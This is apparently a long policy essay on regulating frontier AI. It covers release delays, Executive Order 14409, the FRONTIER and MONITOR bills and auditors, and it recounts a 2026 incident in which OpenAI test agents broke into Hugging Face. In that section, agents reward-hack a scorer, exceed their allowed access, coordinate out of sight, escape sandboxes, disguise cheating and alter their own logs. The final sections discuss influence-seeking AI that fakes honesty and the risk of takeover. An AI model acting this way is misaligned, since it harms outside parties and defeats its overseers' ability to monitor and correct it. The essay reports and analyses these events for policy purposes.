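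OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted its strongest cyber functions. Anthropic had handled biology similarly, with filters for the public and fewer restrictions for vetted users. This approach lets ordinary customers use a model without waiting, but the restrictions have to withstand people who try to get round them. They also have to distinguish attackers from defenders, who may ask the same question about the same program. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will probably refuse some honest engineers, so the developer still needs a way to vet those engineers and give them fuller access.

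### How much time a gate can buy

Withholding a model helps only until attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere. That happens at the latest when an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

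Counting from April, those gaps would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because an average is a poor predictor for any one model, and two models with similar test scores may perform differently in a real attack. Attackers may not have to wait that long if a rival company sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards, or if someone steals the weights. They may have to wait longer if open-weight developers have been training their models on the answers of closed ones, because withholding the closed model would then slow those developers too.

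Defenders need the time because, once a flaw is found, the program's maker has to confirm it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and send it out. Every owner then has to install it. A phone company can update millions of phones within days, but a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service and wait for the manufacturer to approve the change.

Suppose the owners of one group of machines repair half of those still vulnerable every month, while the owners of another group take a year to repair half. The table shows the share of each group that would still be vulnerable when attackers obtained the model. Both rates are invented.

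| Head start for defenders | Half repaired each month | Half repaired each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 94% |
| 4 months | 6% | 79% |
| 7 months | 1% | 67% |

A four-month delay is enough to protect most of the first group. In the second group, two-thirds of the machines are still exposed after seven months, and a few more months would change little. Money for staff and replacement equipment would probably help their owners more than a longer delay. It also makes sense to give these owners access first, since they have the most work to do.

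The number of flaws defenders find is a poor measure of what they have achieved with a head start. A model may find flaws faster than a small team of volunteers can repair them, and a repair protects nobody until owners install it. Publishing a repair can also alert attackers to the flaw, which leaves owners who are slow to install the repair worse off. A better measure would be the share of exposed machines running the repaired version when a comparable open-weight model appears. Researchers would also have to compare this share with the share for similar software that nobody had examined with the model, because owners install some repairs anyway. Without that comparison, researchers would know how long the head start was (four to seven months) but not how well defenders used it.

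Delaying release matters most for the huge amount of software that predates these models. Software makers can check new programs with the best available model before selling them. But the next model may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders may need another head start with each generation.

### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

Governments first got access to unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements, in which a company lets a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute test a model before release. The testers can warn the company about what they find, and the company can then repair its safeguards or delay the launch. But it can also ignore the warning or stop sharing its models, so these agreements work best with the companies that least need supervision.

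Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, sets out a more formal but still voluntary scheme. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that these partners would receive the model before any broad public release. Developers may also make it available to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Including these operators makes sense because they are likely to include some of the slowest to repair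 their systems.

The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. A longer review would give officials more time to test the model, but 90 days would use up about three-quarters of a four-month gap with open-weight developers, compared with a quarter for a 30-day review. If only officials can use the model during the review, the shorter period may be better for the hospitals and utilities that get access next. Giving both groups access at once would avoid the problem, but outsiders would then have the model before the government knows how dangerous it is.

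The order states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, but officials keep their powers under other laws. The export controls on Fable 5 came in the same month. A company that knows the government can use such powers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Mondaq likewise expects participation to be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

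The next president can also easily revoke an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. Companies and infrastructure operators cannot plan years ahead around rules that may disappear after an election.

In September the heads of six large technology companies signed a further accord with Trump. It relies mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in October that this was not enough. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his argument that voluntary limits are hard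 to sustain because a company that puts safety first may fall behind its competitors. This is a good argument about release, because a company bears all the losses from delaying its own model, while much of the benefit goes to hospitals and software makers that may never be its customers.

### The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills

Congress has been considering stronger powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block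 dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act also covers development. The other two, FRONTIER and MONITOR, differ mainly in who has to act before a model can be released.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the first version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who deployed a new one would have to publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and risks by the time they deployed it. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to keep assessing whether they were managing catastrophic risks well enough. This duty applied only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at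 least $10 billion on developing AI in the past three years.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

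One provisional order followed by one final order would last 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is close to how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so even without a renewal, the Secretary could hold a model back for much of the time when doing so is useful.

Justifying the order would be harder. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate attacks costing $5 million each would contribute to $5 billion in damage without any one attack reaching $1 billion. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the bill counted only help that was not otherwise publicly available. Once an open-weight model could give the same help, a closed one might no longer meet that part of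 the definition. This is reasonable if the purpose is to buy time, because restricting the closed model would gain little time once the same help was available elsewhere.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which is a serious omission in a system that relies on what outsiders can learn about a company. That version would also have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. She had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive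 of the three, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

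| Legal form | Who decides on release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | The company | The company can release |
| Executive Order 14409 | The company, after up to 30 days of government access if it takes part | The company can release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The company, unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order | The company can release |
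| MONITOR Act | The government | The model stays unreleased |

The last column matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose examiners suspect a model could disable a power grid but cannot show it. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company could go ahead unless the Secretary made a case against the model. Under MONITOR, the company would have to wait for approval. MONITOR is therefore safer if the examiners are right, but it delays the model unnecessarily if they are wrong.

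Neither an emergency order nor a licence can recall published weights. This is a reason to require approval for open-weight models, even if hosted models face a lighter rule.

### The case against licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes licensing. One general argument against it is that officials could use it for purposes unrelated to safety. A company that had criticised the president might wait longer for a licence than one that had praised him, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the delay was about security. The July version of FRONTIER guards against this with written findings, expiry dates and court review. A licensing law could include the same protections, along with published criteria and a deadline for each decision.

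Supporters of licensing can also reply that informal pressure is more open to abuse than licensing. If Hashim and colleagues are right that MONITOR would formalise current practice, companies already need something like approval from officials who do not have to publish the standard they apply. The supporters seem right on this point. Repealing a licensing law would not restore a free market in AI models as long as the government could still use export controls or threaten a company's reputation.

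Delaying release also does harm. A small charity may need the model to find flaws in its software, but it will have to wait, while a large bank on the list of trusted partners can already use the model. Licensing can also protect companies that already have a licence, since a new competitor may lack the staff and money for a long examination. Regulators can reduce this burden by exempting less capable models and paying for some of the tests. They can also widen the list of partners, though every addition makes a leak more likely.

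Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned in March that rules too strict for the risk "may invite legal challenge". His group wants one national standard in place of many state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding the state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is hardly evidence against a short delay for a few very capable models.

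American law cannot hold back developers in other countries, so an American licence is useful in proportion to the lead of the companies it covers. If a foreign company publishes an equally capable model a month later, the licence will have given defenders one month. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the lead was still several months on cyber tasks. The regulator should measure the gap regularly and allow a model's release once attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

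A power to delay release for a fixed period seems to fit the threat of hacking better than an open-ended licence. The government would have to say what defenders should accomplish during the delay, and to justify any extension. Biological weapons may require a stricter rule on published model weights, because people cannot fix weaknesses in their bodies as they can in software.

WPXI reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law, and that Trump had resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Schiff's MONITOR bill had no Republican sponsor when he introduced it, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER bill.

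### Holding back several generations of models

*The Economist* has warned about the consequences of holding back several generations of models. If a company finished a new generation every four months and kept the last three to itself, its staff would be working with models about a year ahead of anything the public had used. Independent researchers would be studying out-of-date systems, and businesses would be preparing for the wrong abilities. If the withheld models were stolen or suddenly released, defenders would face three generations of progress at once.

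The company and any officials with access to the withheld models would have an advantage over everyone else. They could use the models to find flaws in other people's systems or to build the next model faster. Restricting release to protect the public could therefore concentrate power among the few people who have access.

These dangers are a reason to keep each delay short and to let outsiders examine a model while the company withholds it. Project Glasswing let some defenders examine a model this way, and a regulator could require companies to admit independent researchers too. Schiff called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies who could evaluate risks and report them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors would at least make it harder for a company to hide how far ahead its internal models were.

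Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal on 30 November. He suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also supported letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. A waiting period would keep a company from using all the time before release to move further ahead. But someone would have to check that the company was waiting, because the work would take place on its own computers.

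A rule that covers only release could make the imbalance worse, since a company waiting for approval would still have good reason to use the model internally. The July version of FRONTIER addressed this by requiring large developers to have a safety framework for internal use and by letting the Secretary suspend that use in an emergency. A model that can hack may also attack outside systems while the company is still testing it, even if no customers have access.

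## The Hugging Face break-in: harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The model that led the attack was an internal research prototype with no customers, so a rule that applied only after release would not have covered it.

### What the agents did

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents ran on the prototype and others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. They worked without the kind of safeguards OpenAI puts on its products. The experts who built the test suspected that a few of its problems might be unsolvable. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI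 attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found the agents behaved worst when they had a problem that might be unsolvable and a lot of computing time to spend on it.

OpenAI asked two research organisations to examine the events of 7–13 July: METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control systems that may misbehave. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

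The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting a cheat. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any of the problems, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The attack is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its developers never intended.

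The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, and it said so publicly the day after. The activity that led to the attack began in May, and OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have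 prompted a faster response.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems in pre-release tests. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

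### Two pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The two-week pause applied to training aimed at deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

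The pause is only partly evidence that OpenAI learned from the break-in. The company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to it, and it was also worried about the hacking abilities of Astra, a different unreleased model. Still, one change directly addresses the July failure. Automatic monitors should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must stop the run if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this works, OpenAI will respond in about an hour to the kind of activity it took a week to discover in July. OpenAI expects the new controls to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

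In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training restarted 11 days after the pause began, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune, so the pause started on 20 September. A wire report, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake because it would mean OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

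Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from their pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Since July, OpenAI has also been searching its records for other incidents, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them may never have noticed it. Hugging Face, a technology company, caught the attack within days, but a small charity or a rural clinic would probably take longer to detect one or miss it entirely.

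### Poor security or a new kind of danger

Some evidence suggests that the break-in was an ordinary failure of security engineering. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told *Fortune* that closely tracking what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had watched only its riskiest work closely, and a simple configuration error led to the September incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious (Fortune (2026)). If security was the whole problem, companies can solve it without a theory of AI systems' goals, by isolating sensitive systems, checking the logs and repairing flaws, as a bank would.

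Carreira gave his opinion a month before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, which are more troubling. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that hacking an outside company was not part of the task, and most of them continued anyway. A handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, but none did. Many tried to make the cheating look legitimate, and some altered the records of their own actions. Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but it does not explain why hundreds of copies organised to attack another company. Researchers therefore doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

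The investigators' conclusions about motives are less certain than their count of the agents. They had six days at OpenAI and so much data that they relied heavily on AI systems to read it. Those systems sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. Research by Anthropic and others has also found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acted.

The disagreement affects how long a repair will last. If the problem was careless engineering, a company that fixes its test environment can keep using it for later models. If more capable agents keep finding new ways out, every generation will need stronger containment, and success in containing the last one will be weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's exercise before it resumed training gives some support to both views. Its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI found no easy route to the internet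 that they could use without its monitors noticing.

A regulator can act without settling this. Even if poor engineering was entirely to blame, the damage extended to a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. That is a good reason for a security standard that applies during testing.

### What a rule could have changed

The break-in meets most of the conditions for trial and error. Hugging Face noticed and survived it, and OpenAI traced it within days and could stop its own agents. Speed was the weak point, because hundreds of agents were using the same way into Hugging Face within hours, long before OpenAI knew about the attack. The first round of corrections also failed to prevent another escape in September, though it did much less damage.

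A release gate would not have prevented the attack and might have made a similar one more likely. The agents were taking a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test that a gate relies on. To find out what a model can do, a developer often has to relax its safeguards and give it plenty of time. A government that requires more of these tests should therefore also require a secure place to run them.

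The break-in caused harm before release, which Barten's division leaves out. It supports earlier rules but also learning from mistakes, because OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. Those lessons may be useful against much larger dangers. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Nobody can know how many warnings there will be, but if later agents are better at hiding what they do, companies may discover the next incident much later or not at all.

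How much anyone learns from an incident also depends on who investigates it. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders to investigate and giving them about 1,300 agent transcripts, but it chose which week they would study. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. No company has to agree to this yet, so one with more to hide could refuse.

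### Which laws cover a model before release

The EU's AI Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. But like the Act's rules for high-risk systems, these rules exclude most research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act may therefore not cover incidents in controlled test environments. The rules might apply to GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI offers it in Europe, but probably not to the prototype that led the attack.

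A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they are meeting these duties. Companies that follow it assess risks during development as well as afterwards, which is useful for a model intended for customers. The code helps little with a prototype that a company never intends to sell, because it only adds detail to duties in the Act.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers more of this stage. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of a model that gets round its developer's oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of how they have assessed the risks from internal use. But the law defines a catastrophic risk with almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the July version of FRONTIER, so a company could break into dozens of businesses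 without coming near those thresholds.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California law and the European code on 28 May, about six weeks before the main attack. The framework applies its risk assessments to models deployed to the public, but to internal models only "in some cases", which concern the risk of a model getting round oversight. That is the relevant risk here. But the agents were already preparing the ground for the attack in May, and OpenAI did not know about their message board, so it could not assess what they were doing there.

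SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Three of the law's four categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The break-in might qualify, since the agents deceived the people running ExploitGym, which tested hacking rather than deception. But a company could plausibly argue that the risk of catastrophe had not increased. A simpler duty to report every unauthorised entry into someone else's systems would leave much less room to dispute whether an incident must be reported.

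Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which could help show whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework. For an incident like this one, auditors would need access to the company's internal test environments and records. An auditor who saw only released models and written policies would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI in June.

Older law applies at every stage, since breaking into computers was illegal long before anyone regulated AI. But criminal law usually requires intent, and Delangue said he believed OpenAI had none. A civil claim would be more promising, because Hugging Face knows who harmed it, both companies have records and OpenAI can pay. The incident also resembles the near misses for which Weil would award punitive damages. A lawsuit would give every developer a reason to secure its tests, but a regulator would not learn from it that a company had lost track of its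 agents.

The emergency orders in FRONTIER could have kept a company from restarting too early, but nobody could have used them in time to stop the July attack, because even OpenAI did not know there was an emergency. On 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to provide safety documentation before they continue frontier training, a narrower demand than the calls to slow all developers.

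### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most proposals regulate either particular models or particular uses of AI. To cover this stage, they would instead regulate the few large companies that develop the most powerful systems. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change faster than regulators can write rules for each one.

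They argue that rules for uses can burden development as much as rules for models do, because customers facing high compliance costs will buy less AI. Rules for models can miss some of a system's capabilities, because a powerful system may combine several models with other software, and what it can do depends partly on how much computing power it has while it runs. A fixed compute threshold will also cover more developers each year as computing gets cheaper.

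Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest that the law should apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or on compute passes a certain amount. They expect this to cover five to ten American firms. If the price of a training run fell from $100 million to $10 million, many more companies could afford to train a model above the old compute threshold, but the leading developers would probably still spend far more than the others, so a spending threshold would need revising less often.

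The duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects research secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff. This suits the Hugging Face case well because the danger came from 1,200 agents working together, with weak monitoring and a large computing budget. Examining one copy of one model might therefore have revealed very little. The duties would also apply whether or not the company had released the prototype or ever planned to.

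A spending threshold will miss some dangerous work. A small company could buy access to a strong model or download an open-weight one, run hundreds of agents in a badly secured environment and cause a similar incident for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim their approach should replace all others, and the law could also require basic security from anyone who tests agents that can hack. The largest developers will still usually be the first to test the most capable models, so it makes sense to regulate them first.

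Their proposal mainly determines whom the law covers, and they deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. A government could require regulated companies only to publish reports, or it could inspect their test environments and order them to stop. Ball opposes licensing, but a supporter could use the same spending threshold to decide who needs a licence. Regulating the developer would close the gap before release only if the duties covered internal testing and someone outside the company could check compliance.

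### The White House deadline for outside auditors

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is the closest national equivalent of such a check. Under it, the companies should monitor their models during training as well as deployment, in particular to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Each company should also have an internal oversight team, an independent auditor and a board committee to make sure it fixes the problems they find, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

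On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines after officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines are no more binding than the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding.

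An auditor can therefore start work a month before the company must have any minimum standards to audit against. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Huijts thinks European competition law may allow such talks if they do not keep new companies out of the market. But companies that write their own standards and choose their own auditors have an incentive to make both undemanding. They may also withhold the results, as some employers in New York did after paying for bias audits of their hiring software.

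Even so, outside auditors with enough access could improve on what happened in July. They could test whether monitors raise an alarm within half an hour, for instance by staging a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty. They could also verify that a company has fixed the flaws it says it has, which METR and Redwood Research had not been able to confirm at OpenAI by October. Congress could make this work more dependable by requiring the audits, setting a minimum standard and having auditors report serious failures to the government as well as to the company that pays them.

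## Gradual loss of human control: slow harm that may be permanent

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because its own staff had started them and nobody depended on their work. Withdrawing AI systems that run a country's companies, courts and police would be much harder, especially if people had spent years handing those jobs over. Each handover might be sensible at the time, but together they could lead to a gradual loss of control, in which economic, political and cultural decisions pass to AI systems until people can no longer steer the outcome.

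Barten had this threat in mind when he argued that governments can regulate some AI dangers by trial and error. He was responding to two scenarios by Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they cannot. A campaign can try many messages on a voter, Bob, and keep the ones that make him more likely to vote for Alice. It cannot use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants, because nobody can score his answer within a few weeks. Machine learning makes it easy to test a huge number of strategies, so it helps campaigns win votes far more than it helps voters choose well.

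Christiano applies this to companies, investors, legislators and the police. Suppose a city judges an automated policing system by the number of complaints it receives. The system might begin by preventing crime and later switch to hiding its failures and discouraging complaints, because that lowers the number more easily. For a while the city can correct this by choosing better measures and forbidding particular tricks. As the system becomes more complex, people need another AI to find the tricks, and they have to judge that AI by something measurable too.

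People may get richer as they lose control, and experts may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down on AI falls behind its rivals. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. This makes it hard to regulate by trial and error, because regulators learn about harm from complaints, incident reports and surveys. If an AI system had learned to improve those numbers, regulators would mistake it for a success.

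His second scenario concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because good scores get it deployed. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. One reason for hope, he says, is that training changes a system gradually, so it may settle on roughly the intended goal before it is sophisticated enough to pretend. But if it does learn to pretend, testing may not help, because when a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain it.

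For years these systems would mostly be useful. Now and then one might fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If engineers deal with small failures quickly, people may never see a medium-sized one that serves as a warning. Eventually people would depend on so much automation that they could not recover if a large part of it failed at once.

Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the disruption pushes others into conditions outside their training. Influence-seeking systems also lose their reason to behave well, because the institutions that rewarded them are collapsing. They can do this damage without a common plan, as depositors do in a bank run. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they probably could not remove the capable systems that remained.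 It could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

### Barten's four reasons

Barten put the chance that these two scenarios would lead to an existential catastrophe below 0.1%. His first reason is that each AI system would be far from able to take over alone. If many systems could do so, he argues, even a slight mismatch between one system's goals and people's, such as a conflict over resources, would lead to a successful takeover long before AI had spread through society. This argument makes Christiano's scenarios less likely, but partly by replacing them with the risk of a sudden takeover by one system.

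Barten also expects each system to run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%. The systems would have different goals, because an American advertising company and the Chinese army would use them for different purposes. One system would have no reason to increase another's influence unless it gained something from doing so. He therefore expects separate failures rather than correlated ones.

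A shared cause can make AI systems fail together even if their goals differ. As an invented example, suppose ten essential services, such as electricity, payments and food distribution, each rely on a different AI system, and each system has a 10% chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. Now suppose a war comes once a century on average and raises each system's chance of failure to 90% for that year. Each system's average yearly risk rises only from 10% to 10.8%, but all ten now fail together about once in 290 years. A regulator who studied the systems one at a time could easily miss this increase in the risk of joint failure.

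Barten's fourth reason is timing. He expects companies and governments to put AI into powerful positions over decades, with systems arriving years apart. If one system does a job badly, the organisation using it can improve the next one or give the job back to a person. This is a good argument about an organisation's first adoption of AI, but a weaker one about updates, because many organisations may use the same model and receive an update at about the same time. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users within two days.

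Even if everything failed at once, the result might not be an existential catastrophe. Barten points out that isolated peoples in the Amazon can survive without the outside world, and that billions of other people have little to do with AI. Europe recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years. He also thinks a permanent dictatorship would require well-functioning, coordinated systems, which would be missing if many systems broke down. These are strong reasons to doubt that accidents alone would cause extinction, but they are less relevant if capable AI systems survive the accident and keep people from recovering.

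### Who would stop the factory

Barten gives the example of an AI-run company that uses too much oxygen. He expects public outcry, lawsuits and political pressure, and plenty of time to regulate. This would require somebody to measure the oxygen and publish the result, a court to hear the case, legislators to pass a law, and officials who are able to shut the factory, all jobs that people do today.

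One commenter replied that this would work only early on, before people lost effective control of the media and government. After that, AI systems would settle the matter by bargaining with one another, and people's objections would count only if some of the systems cared about them. Another commenter expected AI systems to be good at cooperating, because people train them to cooperate and because they might find bargains that people would miss, such as one between an advertising system in America and a military system in China.

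Others argued that AI could cause human extinction without planning to, just as people have destroyed many species and nearly destroyed chimpanzees. One commenter put the chance of human extinction in Christiano's scenarios at about 90%. That figure is so far from Barten's 0.1% largely because Barten had pictured AI too weak to take over, while his critics pictured systems that could already outthink people. An early commenter on *What failure looks like* had complained that its wording encouraged this confusion by hiding the role of force. By that stage any effective army would be automated, so people could not win a fight over the factory.

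Barten accepted part of this. He now understood the scenarios to involve superhuman systems in positions such as chief executive or head of state, and agreed that they could cause extinction, deliberately or as a side effect, if they all worked together. He still thought this unlikely, but was no longer confident enough to put an upper limit on its probability.

His revised argument relies on a balance of power among the AI systems. If an AI chief executive used up the oxygen, an AI journalist would have good reason to report it, and an AI policymaker would write a rule against it. He also expects nearly everyone to know about the danger before it becomes serious, since his organisation's research found that about 19% of the public already did. He cites a ban on smartphones during lessons in Dutch secondary schools as evidence that societies can ban harmful uses.

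The balance of power works only if the journalist and the policymaker are still working for people. Barten thinks an AI that did not reliably do its job would never get such a post, so he sees little need for technical research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to reduce this risk. He suggests that alignment could increase the risk, because people would trust reliable systems with more power. But the systems in Christiano's second scenario get their posts by appearing reliable, so people would need alignment research to know whether the journalist is really working for them.

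The smartphone ban is also an easy case. Schools gave up little, and no country fell behind militarily or economically because of it. A ban on AI systems serving as chief executives would be much harder to keep if companies run by AI were outperforming the rest.

### A coordinated takeover by many systems

Barten treats a deliberate takeover by a group of AI systems as a separate threat, and he considers it more likely than Christiano's scenarios to end in an existential catastrophe. He compares it with the later Roman Empire, which handed more and more of its defence to frontier tribes of doubtful loyalty. This worked for a long time, but eventually coalitions of these tribes invaded. Similarly, an AI might lead a team of other systems, and perhaps people, that grew stronger than the most powerful organisation still led by people, such as NATO.

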